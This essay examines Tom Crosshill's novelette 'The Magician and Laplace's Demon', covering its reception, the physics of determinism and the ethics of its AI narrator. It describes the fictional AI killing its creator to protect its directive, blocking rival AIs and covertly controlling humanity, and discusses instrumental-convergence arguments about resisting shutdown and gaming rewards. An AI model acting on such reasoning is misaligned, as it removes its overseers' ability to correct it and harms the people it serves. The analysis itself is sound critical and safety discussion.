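# Tom Crosshill's "The Magician and Laplace's Demon"

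## The plot, the author and the reception

"The Magician and Laplace's Demon" is a novelette by the Latvian writer Tom Crosshill. The American online magazine Clarkesworld published it in December 2014, and the following year it was a finalist for the Nebula Award, a major science fiction prize. Its narrator is an artificial intelligence that secretly manages human affairs for humanity's good. Over many centuries the AI hunts down the magicians, people whose acts it cannot predict, until only one remains. Crosshill introduces the story on his website with the question "What if magic is real".

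The demon of the title comes from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814, as the physicist Sean Carroll recounts in *On Determinism* (2011), Laplace was thinking through the implications of Newton's mechanics. He imagined a vast intelligence, later nicknamed a demon, that knew all the laws of physics and the exact state of the universe at one moment. It could calculate everything else, past and future, from the paths of the planets down to those of single atoms. The philosopher Jenann Ismael specifies in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it would need to know the position and momentum of every particle. Positions alone would not be enough, because they do not show which way anything is moving.

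The thought experiment is based on determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If determinism is true, a tossed coin was always going to land the way it did, because the force of the thumb, the height of the throw and the movement of the air determined the result. People call the result chance only because they did not know those things. Determinism is a claim about the world, and the demon is a way of picturing it, so a world could be deterministic even if no mind could ever collect the data. But if nothing earlier determined how even one event turned out, the demon could not predict that event or anything that depended on it.

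In Crosshill's story, an AI plays the part of Laplace's demon. Laplace's intellect only knows and calculates, but the AI also intervenes, as the critic Lois Tilton (2014) points out in *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, early December*, her column for the trade magazine Locus. The all-knowing entity in Laplace's picture would be God, Tilton writes, but Crosshill's is a program that arranges the best world it can according to its instructions.

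### The author

Tom Crosshill is the pen name of Toms Kreicbergs. According to the biography accompanying his *giant robots teach us life* on the TEDxRiga website, he studied physics at Reed College in Oregon, worked as an investment banker on Wall Street and has operated a nuclear reactor. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Tom Crosshill* lists two earlier short stories that reached the Nebula ballot: "Mama, We Are Zhenya, Your Son", published in the magazine Lightspeed in April 2011, and "Fragmentation, or Ten Thousand Goodbyes", in Clarkesworld a year later.

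Crosshill's "Zhenya" also starts from a disputed question in physics. In an interview for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, he traced it to the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that the human brain relies on quantum effects to compute, and that this accounts for intelligence and self-awareness. Crosshill acknowledged that scientists do not think highly of the proposal, but he was interested in how one might test it. He imagined placing a very young brain in a simulated world that behaved in a quantum way. If the brain learned to predict that world as fluently as people predict the ordinary one, that would be a strong sign that it was using quantum effects, since a brain without them would probably fail. He added that he had not spent much time on that last step.

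In the story, a scientist called Dr. Olga runs this experiment on a boy, Zhenya, and tortures him to make him adapt. She hopes to draw energy from parallel universes. To make that possible, Crosshill invented a conservation law that lets a single universe gain or lose energy as long as the total across all universes stays the same. He acknowledged that he had made the law up, "although along familiar lines".

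"The Magician and Laplace's Demon" also takes an old problem in physics and philosophy, adds one invented rule, this time about magic, and follows it to its furthest consequences.

### The plot

*The Magician and Laplace's Demon, by Tom Crosshill* (2015), a review on the blog Happiness Is Free SF, describes how an engineer creates the AI and directs it to preserve humanity and care for it as best it can. Once it is conscious, the AI kills the engineer, but the directive stays in force. The AI also makes sure that nobody else succeeds in building an artificial intelligence, so it has no rival and no maker to answer to.

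From then on the AI expands. Charles Payseur's review for the magazine Tangent, *Clarkesworld #99, December 2014*, describes a controller that secretly manipulates everything while pursuing its goals of protecting and bettering mankind. Lis Carey, a reader who reviewed the story on Goodreads' *Clarkesworld Magazine, Issue 99, December 2014*, writes that over the centuries it comes to permeate all of human existence. It can also act in person through human bodies it has taken over, which the story calls sleeves.

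When events do not go as the AI had planned, it investigates them and, Tilton reports, finds magic. In this story, magic is the power to choose the outcome of events that look random, and it works only where nobody can prove that anyone used it. The AI meets a magician and learns what she can do, but at first it does not believe her explanation. She makes her case in writing, arguing mainly that a coin's fall, which everyone takes for chance, is really a choice made by magicians.

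If she is right, the AI and the magicians cannot share a universe. According to Tilton, the AI's programming does not allow for a world it cannot predict, and magic cannot work under the perfect surveillance that the AI requires. The Happiness Is Free SF reviewer describes the magicians' cause as preserving freedom in the universe. Frank, a Goodreads reader, enjoyed a reference to Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, and linked to the strip he had in mind. The strip's joke is that the questions of flying saucers and Bigfoot have quietly been settled now that nearly everybody carries a camera phone, and being watched in this way is a real threat to Crosshill's magicians.

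By Carey's account, the hunt goes on for more than a thousand years before the AI finds, by luck, the information that lets it identify magicians. It then eliminates them one by one. It also studies them, because it wants to understand magic as well as be rid of it, and Payseur notes that it feels ignorance as physical pain.

Tilton explains that the amount of magic in the world seems to be finite, so when one magician dies, another gains power. Killing magicians therefore makes the remaining ones more formidable. The limited supply also gives the AI a larger ambition, since it might capture the magic for itself if it could destroy all the magicians.

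In the end, one magician is left in the galaxy, and the AI hopes that her death will unlock the last secrets of the universe. Tilton describes both sides as close to omnipotent by this point and fighting over the nature of the universe. Carey mentions that magic and magicians may be essential to the universe's survival. If they are, the AI cannot finish its hunt without destroying the people it exists to protect. Payseur writes that the AI finds in its opponent something it had never really anticipated, and that its plans unravel. Crosshill does not say plainly who wins, and another Goodreads reviewer, the writer Lance Schonberg, found the outcome still in doubt after the story was over.

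### Publication and awards

The story was one of four new pieces in issue 99 of Clarkesworld, which Neil Clarke edited. Kate Baker read it for the magazine's podcast, according to LanguaTalk's *The Magician and Laplace's Demon by Tom Crosshill (audio)*.

Anthologists soon reprinted the story. Rich Horton chose it for *The Year's Best Science Fiction & Fantasy, 2015 Edition*, Mercedes Lackey included it in *Nebula Awards Showcase 2016*, and Clarke and Sean Wallace included it in *Clarkesworld Year Nine: Volume One* in 2018. Worlds Without End's catalogue entry, *The Magician and Laplace's Demon*, lists those three. Fantastic Fiction's *Tom Crosshill* adds *The Long List Anthology* (2015), edited by David Steffen, and Author Wars' *The Magician and Laplace's Demon* adds *The Year's Top Ten Tales of Science Fiction 7*, a 2015 e-book and audio collection.

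"The Magician and Laplace's Demon" was one of six finalists for the Nebula Award for novelettes, stories of between 7,500 and 17,500 words. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America vote for the award, which went to Alaya Dawn Johnson's "A Guide to the Fruits of Hawai'i". Some catalogues date Crosshill's nomination to 2014, the year of publication, and others to 2015, the year of the ceremony. The story came 20th among novelettes in the Locus readers' poll, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database. It also made the shortlist for the WSFA Small Press Award, which the Washington Science Fiction Association gives to short fiction from small publishers.

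Author Wars also credits the story with a Hugo nomination, which is true only in the sense that some voters nominated it. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the Hugos in two rounds. In the first, each nominator may name up to five works in a category, and the works with the most support become the finalists. Locus' *2015 Hugo and Campbell Award Finalists* (2015) does not list Crosshill's story among the novelettes. According to *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015), published by Sasquan, that year's convention, the story was on 54 of the 1,031 novelette ballots (5.2 percent) and tied for ninth place with Ruthanna Emrys's "The Litany of Earth". Voters named 314 different novelettes, and the last to reach the final ballot had 72 votes.

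That year's ballot was unusual because two campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, had circulated lists of works for their supporters to nominate together. Their block votes easily outweighed those of other fans, which were scattered over hundreds of titles. The fan news site File 770 (2015) counted six categories filled entirely by nominees from the two lists. The five novelettes with the most nominating votes had between 165 and 267 each, while the next had 72.

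After the convention released its figures, the novelist Tobias Buckell worked out what the fiction ballots would have looked like without the slates. The blogger Ampersand (2015) reproduced his lists in *Hugo Awards Are In; Puppies Lose Big; The Alternative Nominees*, and "The Magician and Laplace's Demon" is among the five novelettes. The next story down had 46 votes, eight fewer than Crosshill's. Crosshill would therefore probably have had a place on the ballot, but this is not certain, because Buckell's list assumes that none of the slate titles would have got there without the campaigns. A commenter on Ampersand's post made the same point about a short story that the slates had backed, noting that it was impossible to tell from the totals how many of its votes came from outside the campaigns.

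*The Long List Anthology* collects stories in this position. Its subtitle, *More Stories From the Hugo Award Nomination List*, may well be why the database lists the nomination.

### The reviews

Tilton marked this story as recommended, the only one of the issue's four new stories to get that rating. She likes speculative fiction that draws on philosophy as well as physics, and she admired the balance between the two opponents, the account of magic, and the treatment of freedom. She saw a contradiction at the centre of the story, that the AI is the least free being in its own deterministic universe. Her one complaint was about the last line.

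Payseur also enjoyed the story, calling it "definitely a fun read" and comparing it to a piece of clockwork that seems orderly but has random chance at its core. However, he reserved the word "recommended" for another story in the issue, Dominica Phetteplace's "No Vera There", whose supposed profundity Tilton had failed to see.

Other readers mostly liked the story. In *Nebula Novelette Review 2015*, David Steffen (2015) ranked it first among the Nebula finalists he had read, though he had time for only three of the six before the voting deadline. The contest held his interest because both sides were enormously powerful in different ways, and he could never tell which would win. He reprinted the story in his own anthology later that year. The Happiness Is Free SF reviewer gave it "a strong 3 stars" and found the AI and its enemies complex and worth attention. On Goodreads, Ben Nash thought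 the exposition a little heavy-handed in places, but he liked this story best in the issue and kept bringing it up with friends.

One blogger was less enthusiastic early in 2015, calling it a fairly traditional mixture of fantasy and science fiction, decent and well told. A reader replied that it had been the favourite of that week's batch and compared it to the work of Ted Chiang, the American author known for short stories that carefully work through one philosophical or scientific idea. The reader based the comparison on the story's large idea, unusual narrator and odd handling of time, but added that its impact was no more than "nice".

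Reviewers disagreed mainly about the ending. Tilton wished that Crosshill "had resisted the temptation to pound in one last, redundant nail", while Payseur found the final confrontation "deliciously ambiguous". These verdicts seem to conflict, because a closing line is redundant only if readers have already understood the ending, and an ambiguous ending leaves them unsure what it means.

Payseur and Tilton may be talking about different things. Payseur means the outcome of the duel, which was unclear to other reviewers too. Carey ends her review by asking what really happens at the end, and Schonberg could not tell either. Tilton never identifies the line she dislikes or what it repeats, but her complaint comes right after her praise for the story's treatment of freedom and determinism. The likeliest way to reconcile the two reviews seems to be that the last line spells out that theme, which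 annoyed her, without revealing who won.

Schonberg took the openness as a fault. He found the story cleverly written and enjoyed reading it, but thought it pointless in the end because it resolves neither its events nor its ideas, and because the AI neither grows nor changes. This is an odd criticism of Crosshill, who had said in the Lightspeed interview that traditional circular plots, which end much as they began, frustrated him a little. With "Zhenya" he had wanted to write something more open-ended and to see how far he could take his main character. He also said that he thinks "a story should be in the text", and that close reading ought to turn up an idea or two that is not obvious at first. The ending Payseur describes suits that taste better than one that explains the story in its last line.

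## Determinism, chance and magic that cannot be proved

### Laplace's two claims

The demon appears near the beginning of Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English edition 1902). Laplace takes it as evident that nothing can occur without a cause, and concludes that the present state of the universe is the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next. He then introduces the intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain".

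In the passage, Laplace claims that the future is fixed and that a great enough mind could calculate it. He treats these as one claim, but a future can be fixed without being calculable.

MathPages' *Angels and Archetypes*, an online essay on determinism in physics, gives the extreme example of a universe whose successive states follow the digits of π, with a block of digits for each moment. Chance plays no part in it, yet its inhabitants could not work out what came next, however many digits they recorded. This is because every finite string of digits occurs in π infinitely often, if the digits of π are as evenly distributed as mathematicians believe. The same goes for e, so the inhabitants could not tell which of the two numbers their universe was following.

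Laplace's confidence in calculation came from astronomy. Edmond Halley recognized that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the start of April 1759. It did so in mid-March, which Laplace counts as a success. He believed that the same regularity exists everywhere. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and chance is only a name for ignorance. He groups magic with astrology as an error that people absorb in childhood and that science has driven out of educated minds.

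### The magician's argument

Crosshill's magician also thinks that chance is an illusion, but she draws the opposite conclusion. The passage that Tilton quotes from her letter to the AI comes down to four steps:

1. Nothing inside the universe determines how a coin falls.
2. There is no such thing as true randomness.
3. Therefore a choice determines how the coin falls.
4. Magicians make these choices.

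Or, as she puts it, "There is only choice. And we magicians are the choosers."

The first step is false for ordinary coins. A coin that leaves the thumb heads up at two metres per second, turning 25 times a second, falls back to the hand about 0.41 seconds later. It has made 10.2 turns and shows heads. With five percent more spin, it makes 10.7 turns and shows tails. The result looks random because few people can control their thumbs that finely, but the coin's speed and spin determine it, and both are inside the universe.

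She could answer that something undetermined happened earlier, perhaps in the nerves of the hand, and that the toss magnified it. Small causes can have large effects. In *Locating possible sources of physical indeterminism* (2014), the physicist Karl Svozil recalls James Clerk Maxwell's 1873 example of a rock balanced on a mountainside, which the slightest disturbance will send down one way or the other. But she would still need an event that nothing determined, and instability alone does not supply one. *A Quantum Roll of the Dice*, in the magazine Orbiter, explains that chaotic motion magnifies tiny errors in what an observer knows, which prevents prediction in practice, while the motion itself remains determined.

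Quantum theory may supply one. An atom with surplus energy will eventually release it as a particle of light. Physicists can measure the half-life of such atoms, the time half of a large sample takes to do this, very precisely, but nobody can predict when a particular atom will do it. In 1926 Max Born said that he was inclined to give up determinism in the world of atoms, and most physicists have since agreed with him. This suits the story, since Payseur describes its magic as quantum improbability expanding to the large scale. But Born's view supports her first step only by weakening the second, because it makes the atom's timing truly random.

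Bell's theorem, which the physicist John Bell proved in 1964, restricts what any hidden cause at work in the atom could be like. In a game that illustrates this restriction, two players sit too far apart to signal to each other. Each receives a red or a blue card at random and answers yes or no. They win by giving different answers if both cards are red and the same answer otherwise. Players who agree on their answers beforehand can win at most three rounds in four on average, because no set of answers works for all four combinations of cards. But players who base their answers on measurements of entangled particles, which share a single quantum state, can win about 85 percent of the time. Experiments with entangled particles have repeatedly exceeded the limit for prearranged answers. The particles therefore cannot be carrying ready-made answers that are independent of what happens at the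 other end.

Bell's theorem still allows hidden causes that act instantly across a distance. David Bohm published such a theory in 1952. In it, every particle always has a definite position and every event is determined, yet its predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics. Bell's theorem also assumes that the particles' hidden properties are unrelated to which cards the players receive, and a few physicists reject that assumption.

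Svozil himself doubts that quantum events are truly random. Between measurements, the equations of quantum theory turn each state into exactly one later state. A half-silvered mirror seems to let a particle of light through or reflect it at random, each half the time. But if both paths lead to a second such mirror, the original state can be recovered, so the outcome cannot have been settled at the first. He suspects that the apparent randomness comes from the enormous number of particles in the measuring apparatus, which nobody can keep track of. He also thinks that neither determinism nor its opposite can be proved, since nobody can check an event against every possible law to show that none applies. According to MathPages, Einstein similarly held that whether the world is causal depends on the theory one starts from.

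Physics therefore neither refutes nor supports the magician's second step. She argues that the universe contains no mechanism for producing true randomness "because there is no such thing", but this only repeats her claim. To justify the step, she needs Laplace's principle that everything has a cause.

Laplace applied that principle to choices too. He writes that even the freest will cannot act without a motive. If a person in two exactly similar situations acted in one and not in the other, the difference would be an effect without a cause, which is what people mean by blind chance. So either something explains why the magician chose heads, and that determined the coin, or nothing does, and her choice is random, even though she says randomness does not exist.

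Moving the choice outside the universe does not solve this problem. Svozil compares an outside agent to someone playing a computer game. Nothing in the game world determines what the player will do next, so a scientist living in the game would find some events unpredictable. But the player also lives in a world with its own laws, and a demon that knew both worlds might predict every move.

The magician's best reply is that reasons can explain a choice without making it inevitable. If someone picks tea over coffee because she likes tea, her preference explains the choice, even if she might have picked coffee. Some philosophers defend freedom this way, and it would put choice somewhere between mechanism and chance. But the magician would have to abandon Laplace's principle, at least for choices, and could then no longer use it to rule out random coins.

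A simpler problem with the last step is that there are too few magicians. About 37 billion atoms decay every second in a gram of radium. Most visible sunlight comes from atoms giving off light spontaneously, as Svozil notes, and the sun was shining long before anyone practised magic. Unless the magicians choose all these events without knowing it, somebody or something else must be choosing too. The review *The Magician and Laplace's Demon, by Tom Crosshill* suggests a more modest picture, in which magic is the only source of disorder in an otherwise orderly universe. In that universe the coins would go on falling if the last magician died, whereas if her letter is right, nothing would be left to decide how they fall.

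### The rule and the coins

When the magician states the rule that nobody must be able to prove magic, she speaks of violating natural law, which may be too strong. Svozil, following the philosopher and physicist Philipp Frank, distinguishes breaking the laws of nature from using a gap in them. A planet that suddenly swerved off its orbit would break the laws of motion. But where the laws allow several outcomes, a higher power could select one without breaking them. Choosing heads for a single toss would be an intervention of this second kind if the coin really was undetermined, but choosing heads every time would be harder to reconcile with the laws.

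The chance of tossing twenty heads in a row with a fair coin is 1 in 1,048,576. Laplace discusses this run and explains that any particular sequence of twenty tosses is as likely as any other. Regular sequences are rarer only because there are fewer of them, not because they are harder for nature to produce, as some philosophers had thought. With enough people tossing coins, someone will get twenty heads by luck. If a million people each toss twenty coins, the probability that at least one of them gets all heads is about 61 percent.

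Laplace also explains how to reason backwards from an event to its cause. A possible cause is more probable if it was likely beforehand and if it would have made the event likely. If the odds of a given person having magic are one in a trillion, and magic guarantees heads, then each head doubles those odds, because a fair coin lands heads only half the time. Twenty heads raise the odds of magic to about one in a million. Forty bring them to about even, and sixty to about a million to one in favour.

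If each of the million people in the crowd has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a magician, the chance that the crowd contains one is 1 in a million. After exactly one person has tossed twenty heads in a row, it is still about 1 in a million. That person is now the only possible suspect, but the odds that there is a magician at all have hardly changed. A second run by the same person would raise them a great deal. Steffen points out that in the story any one piece of luck might be a coincidence, but the same person can bend the odds repeatedly.

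Besides luck and magic, a two-headed coin could explain the run of heads, and a sceptic will think of that first. If trickery was a million times likelier than magic before the first toss, it is still a million times likelier after forty heads or four hundred, because both predict the same tosses. As long as nobody can examine the coin, a magician's magic can pass for fraud.

Complete surveillance would remove all this cover. An AI that recorded every toss could connect lucky streaks decades and continents apart. It could inspect the coin and the hand, measure the coin's speed and spin, and calculate the result before the coin landed. A single head where mechanics required tails would then expose the magician. As the AI gets better at Laplace's calculation, fewer events look random, and magic works only on events that look random.

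Cheating less would only delay detection. A magician who raised the chance of heads from 50 to 60 percent would bring the same observer to even odds after roughly 1,400 tosses instead of forty. She would be safer wanting a result that nobody could recognize. Laplace imagines finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". Anyone would assume that a person had arranged them, because the word means something, even though that order is no less likely than any other. A magician who had private reasons to want a meaningless-looking series of heads and tails could choose every toss, and the results would look like chance. To catch her, the AI would have to know what she wanted as well as what happened, so complete surveillance would have to include people's wishes.

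Svozil argues that an observer inside the universe can never establish whether an undetermined event was chance or the free choice of an outside agent. This is right if establishing it means being certain. But he also says, following Frank, that an intervention must be systematic and intentional. An agent who systematically gets what it visibly wants will leave evidence, as the forty heads do.

### How much evidence is proof?

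The coins are a problem for Crosshill's rule because proof sounds all or nothing, while the evidence doubles with each toss. No run of heads, however long, rules out luck. If proof means certainty, nobody can ever prove magic from truly undetermined coins, and the AI's statistics are no threat to magic.

The rule might instead mean that magic fails once the odds in its favour pass some limit, say a million to one. But different people start from different odds. Someone who already thought there was one chance in a thousand that the woman with the coin was a magician would reach a million to one after thirty heads, while a sceptic who started at one in a trillion would need sixty. How long her power lasted would then depend on the prior opinions of whoever was watching. A law of nature could set one limit for everybody, or magic could weaken gradually as the evidence mounts. Either would be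 consistent, but a single limit would be arbitrary, and gradual weakening would no longer be the sharp rule that the magician states.

Time makes the problem worse, because a toss that proves nothing today may complete a proof in a thousand years, when someone compares it with other records. If future proof counts, magic today depends on what investigators do later. If it doesn't count, the AI can keep its records and wait. The rule also protects magicians much less than it protects the secret of magic, because the AI can kill a suspect who is only as likely as not to be a magician.

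It also conflicts with the argument in the letter. When the AI watches closely enough to stop the magic, the coin still lands on one side. By her account, neither a mechanism nor chance can have decided it, and now no magician can have chosen it either. The best repair is probably that somebody always chooses, but under observation the choices have to be indistinguishable from luck. A magician could still decide each toss, as long as the results together did not produce anything she wanted that the AI could recognize.

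### Why magic is not like quantum measurement

Payseur finds the story's ideas about the role of the observer interesting, and Tilton compares the magic to a large-scale quantum effect because nobody can observe it at work. The comparison is natural, since in many experiments a particle behaves as if it had taken two paths at once, but not when a detector registers which path it took.

But nobody has to look at the detector. Any physical interaction that leaves a clear enough trace of the path has the same effect. Eugene Wigner and a few other physicists once suggested that consciousness plays a part in measurement, but standard quantum theory does not require it. What counts as a measurement remains disputed. Svozil thinks measurements appear irreversible only because they are hard to undo in practice, which also depends on the apparatus and not on anybody's mind. Crosshill's rule, by contrast,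 is about proof, which requires somebody who could understand the evidence.

Quantum randomness also persists under observation. Physicists can count decays for years, and the better their instruments, the more closely the totals match the predicted probabilities. Magic would appear as a departure from those probabilities, but it fails under the conditions that best test quantum theory.

### A demon inside the world

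Laplace's intelligence observes the universe from outside, but the AI is part of the universe it is trying to predict. This would limit it even if there were no magic and every event were determined. According to Orbiter, the demon would have to be essentially as vast as the universe. A mind inside the universe would also need a complete description of everything, including the memory that stored the description.

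The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that no amount of memory can remove. In "Physical Limits of Inference" (2008), he treats prediction, observation and recollection as the same kind of process, in which somebody sets up a device with a question and the device ends in a state that represents the answer. He shows that every such device has questions it cannot answer correctly. The simplest example is asking the demon, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Whether it answers yes or no, it is wrong. The proof makes no assumptions about the laws of physics or the speed of the computer, so it applies even in a universe that follows Newton's deterministic laws.

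Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both be infallible about each other if each can be set up independently. Suppose the first must predict whether the second will answer yes, and the second must predict whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong. A universe could therefore contain at most one mind of this kind, which is consistent with the AI in the story allowing no other AI to exist.

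A defender of Laplace can fairly reply that these questions concern the demon's own answers, and that it might still be right about every coin and comet. A demon outside the universe would escape the problem completely. Svozil describes a broader limit for observers inside it. In a universe that can contain general-purpose computers, no procedure can predict everything, because no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. What each program will do may be perfectly fixed, so Laplace's first claim survives, but his second fails again because there is no general method for finding it out in advance.

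The AI has a further problem because it acts on its predictions. Suppose it tells the magician whether she will put a coin down heads or tails up, and she has decided to do the opposite of whatever it says. The AI cannot announce a correct prediction to her, although this does not refute determinism, since the announcement and her reaction could both have been fixed from the beginning. The AI could keep its prediction secret, as it does its work in the story, but acting on a prediction can still reveal it. If the AI foresees that a bridge will collapse under a crowd and closes the bridge, the original forecast was wrong. To get it right, the AI must also predict its own response, which depends on the forecast it has not yet finished. A consistent forecast exists for the bridge, namely that the AI will close it and everyone will live, but there may be none for an opponent who watches what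 the AI does and then does the reverse of what it expects.

Failed plans first led the AI to magic, but it should expect some of its plans to fail in any universe, even one where every coin toss follows Newton's laws. It should expect this most when people are reacting to what it does.

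## The AI's goals, its need for control and its freedom

### From protecting people to killing them

The AI's orders are to preserve humanity and care for it, yet it spends more than a thousand years hunting people down. Judging by the reviewers' descriptions, it reasons roughly like this:

1. It must protect humanity.
2. To protect people, it must predict what will happen to them.
3. To predict events it must observe everything, and to keep them on course it must control them.
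4. Anything it cannot predict is a threat.
5. It must therefore understand the magicians and then remove them.

Carey's review on Goodreads comes closest to stating the fourth step: "Magic is unpredictability, and that's not safe".

The first step is vague because "humanity" can mean the species or each of its members. If it means each member, the AI broke its orders when it killed the engineer, and again with every magician. If it means the species, the AI may sacrifice some people for the rest, provided the sacrifices are worth making. The AI behaves as if only the species counts. It even takes over human bodies as sleeves, which is hard to call caring for those people.

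Protection also needs less prediction than the AI assumes. A sea wall works against storms that nobody forecast, and the AI could prepare for magic in the same way, by keeping reserves for when luck turns against it. Its best reply is that magicians, unlike storms, have intentions and can plan around its defences. The AI does need to know more about intelligent opponents, but killing magicians gives the survivors far more reason to oppose it.

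Observation helps with prediction, but only up to a point. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explains that in formal models, the value of information is how much it improves the results an agent can expect from its decisions. This value is never negative, but it is zero for information that will never affect a decision, and in practice collecting information takes time and effort. Control can make life more predictable without making it safer or better, as it does in a prison. The AI also controls people in secret, so nobody can tell it when it is wrong.

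The fourth step is a mistake as it stands, because unpredictable events include lucky escapes. Suppose a magician has a one percent chance of causing a disaster in the next century and a two percent chance of preventing one. Nobody can predict what she will do, but people are safer with her alive. The AI could answer that a careful guardian should give more weight to bad surprises than to good ones, because humanity can do without good luck but cannot recover from extinction. That is reasonable, but the same caution is also a reason not to kill the last magician.

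Her death could not be undone either, and it would destroy everyone if the universe turned out to need magic. Under the directive, killing her makes sense only if leaving her alive is more likely to destroy humanity. If the AI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the universe needs magic, then to justify killing her it must think she is more likely than that to destroy humanity. The earlier killings did not carry this risk, because the magic passed to the survivors. But they made her the AI's most powerful opponent, and killing her is more dangerous than any killing before it.

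The AI cannot safely find out whether the universe needs magic before it kills the magician, because an experiment good enough to prove anything about magic would also stop magic from working. The AI could learn the answer by killing her, but by then it would be too late to use that answer.

A truce might have served the directive better. The AI could have left some places unwatched in return for the magicians' promise not to endanger other people. Bostrom points out that an agent can make its promises credible by adopting a final goal of keeping them, which it pursues for its own sake, and letting others verify that it has this goal. But the AI works in secret, so it would have to reveal itself first, and after centuries of killing it would have trouble finding a magician willing to trust it.

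### The directive, the pain and the hope of magic

The directive explains why the AI manages human affairs and why it investigates when a plan fails. It could also explain killing a magician who endangered many people. It does not explain why the AI would take the risk of killing the last magician, or why it is so anxious to understand magic first.

The AI's second motive is the physical pain that Payseur says it feels when it doesn't know something. It studies the magicians, though it could kill each one as soon as it identified her if it cared only about safety. Terry Weyna writes in Fantasy Literature's *Here are the novelettes nominated for a 2014 Nebula Award* that in the final encounter, the AI believes it has drugged the last magician and made her helpless. It expects her to reveal how she has been manipulating a governing body without its noticing.

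The AI's pain alone is a poor reason to kill her, since she can't answer questions once she is dead. Perhaps the AI expects to learn something from the killing itself, or it may want to end its pain by eliminating the mystery instead of solving it. If magic is the only source of disorder in the universe, as the review *The Magician and Laplace's Demon, by Tom Crosshill* describes it, nothing unexplained will happen again once magic is gone.

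The AI might also switch off the pain. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro discussed a similar temptation in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess-playing robot that keeps a count of its wins in memory could increase the count without playing. This would work if its goal were to make the number as large as possible, but not if its goal were to win real games. Crosshill's AI keeps investigating for centuries, so it seems to want real knowledge, or at least to regard the pain as a useful warning. But if harmless mysteries also cause it pain, it will seek information that its directive does not require.

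Tilton identifies the third motive, the possibility that the AI could capture all the magic for itself. This motive best explains its plan to kill the last magician. Its directive is a reason to spare her as long as the universe may need magic, and its curiosity is a reason to keep her alive for questioning, but the AI can have her magic only if she dies. Capturing it might even ensure the universe's survival, since the AI would then hold the magic the universe needed.

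The AI may not be able to use the magic it captures, because its own surveillance would stop the magic from working. To use it, the AI would have to leave part of the world, and perhaps part of its own mind, unobserved, and so accept the kind of ignorance that it had killed the magicians to end.

### What almost any goal requires

The AI needs no special motive to kill its creator, prevent rivals or extend its control. These acts resemble instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with its other aims. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals from alteration and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. In his talk, he said the chess robot would resist being turned off because it couldn't win games while off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines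 and steal resources, without any malice.

Bostrom divides the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will often want the same means, including survival, keeping their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Both men had published before Crosshill's story appeared, but the resemblance does not show that he had read them.

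Killing the engineer fits two of these instrumental goals. The engineer was the person most likely to know how to switch the AI off and how to rewrite its directive. An AI that wants to protect humanity next year has a reason to make sure it will still exist then and still want to protect humanity, so killing the person who gave the orders is consistent with continuing to obey them.

By preventing rivals, the AI becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious opposition that can decide policy for the whole world. A second superintelligence with a different goal might compete with it for every resource and undo every plan. The AI failed to prevent opposition from the magicians.

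The AI's control spreads because its directive is open-ended. Even a modest goal can lead to endless activity. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep counting and inspecting them, and acquire more resources for further checks, because a small chance of a mistake always remains. Nobody can ever finish preserving humanity, so Crosshill's AI always has another danger to look for. Surveillance is part of that search. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, lists spying, breaking in and better sensors among the ways such systems will seek information.

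The comparison is imperfect because the AI is supposed to care about people and the chess robot does not. If the AI kills a person, it damages part of what its directive tells it to preserve. Instrumental convergence gives the AI a reason to remove the engineer, but that reason may not outweigh the engineer's life. The AI might instead have hidden, or copied itself somewhere out of reach.

The AI's pain at ignorance is a drive in the everyday sense, like hunger, and is not part of the argument. Omohundro uses "drive" for any tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that people fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, which nobody would normally call a drive. An AI without feelings would still have reason to investigate magic if magic upset its plans, but only until further knowledge made no difference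 to them.

Philosophers still disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he says the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which describes Crosshill's AI. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the idea that rational agents will preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not irrational for failing to pursue it, because it no longer has that goal. This is less reassuring about a planner like the AI, which still has its goal when it decides whether to let anyone change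 that goal.

### Giving an AI its goal

In the story, the AI adopts the engineer's instruction as its goal, and trouble comes from how it carries the instruction out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a simple case of this kind, in which a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

Real developers have an earlier problem, because they can write down how they want a language model to behave but cannot insert that text into it as a goal. They train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that its answers score better, and whatever aims it has are a product of that process. Those aims may differ from what the developers wrote, even if the model can recite their instructions perfectly. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, raised this worry at the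 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. If training rewards high scores instead of real help, a model may learn to game the grading.

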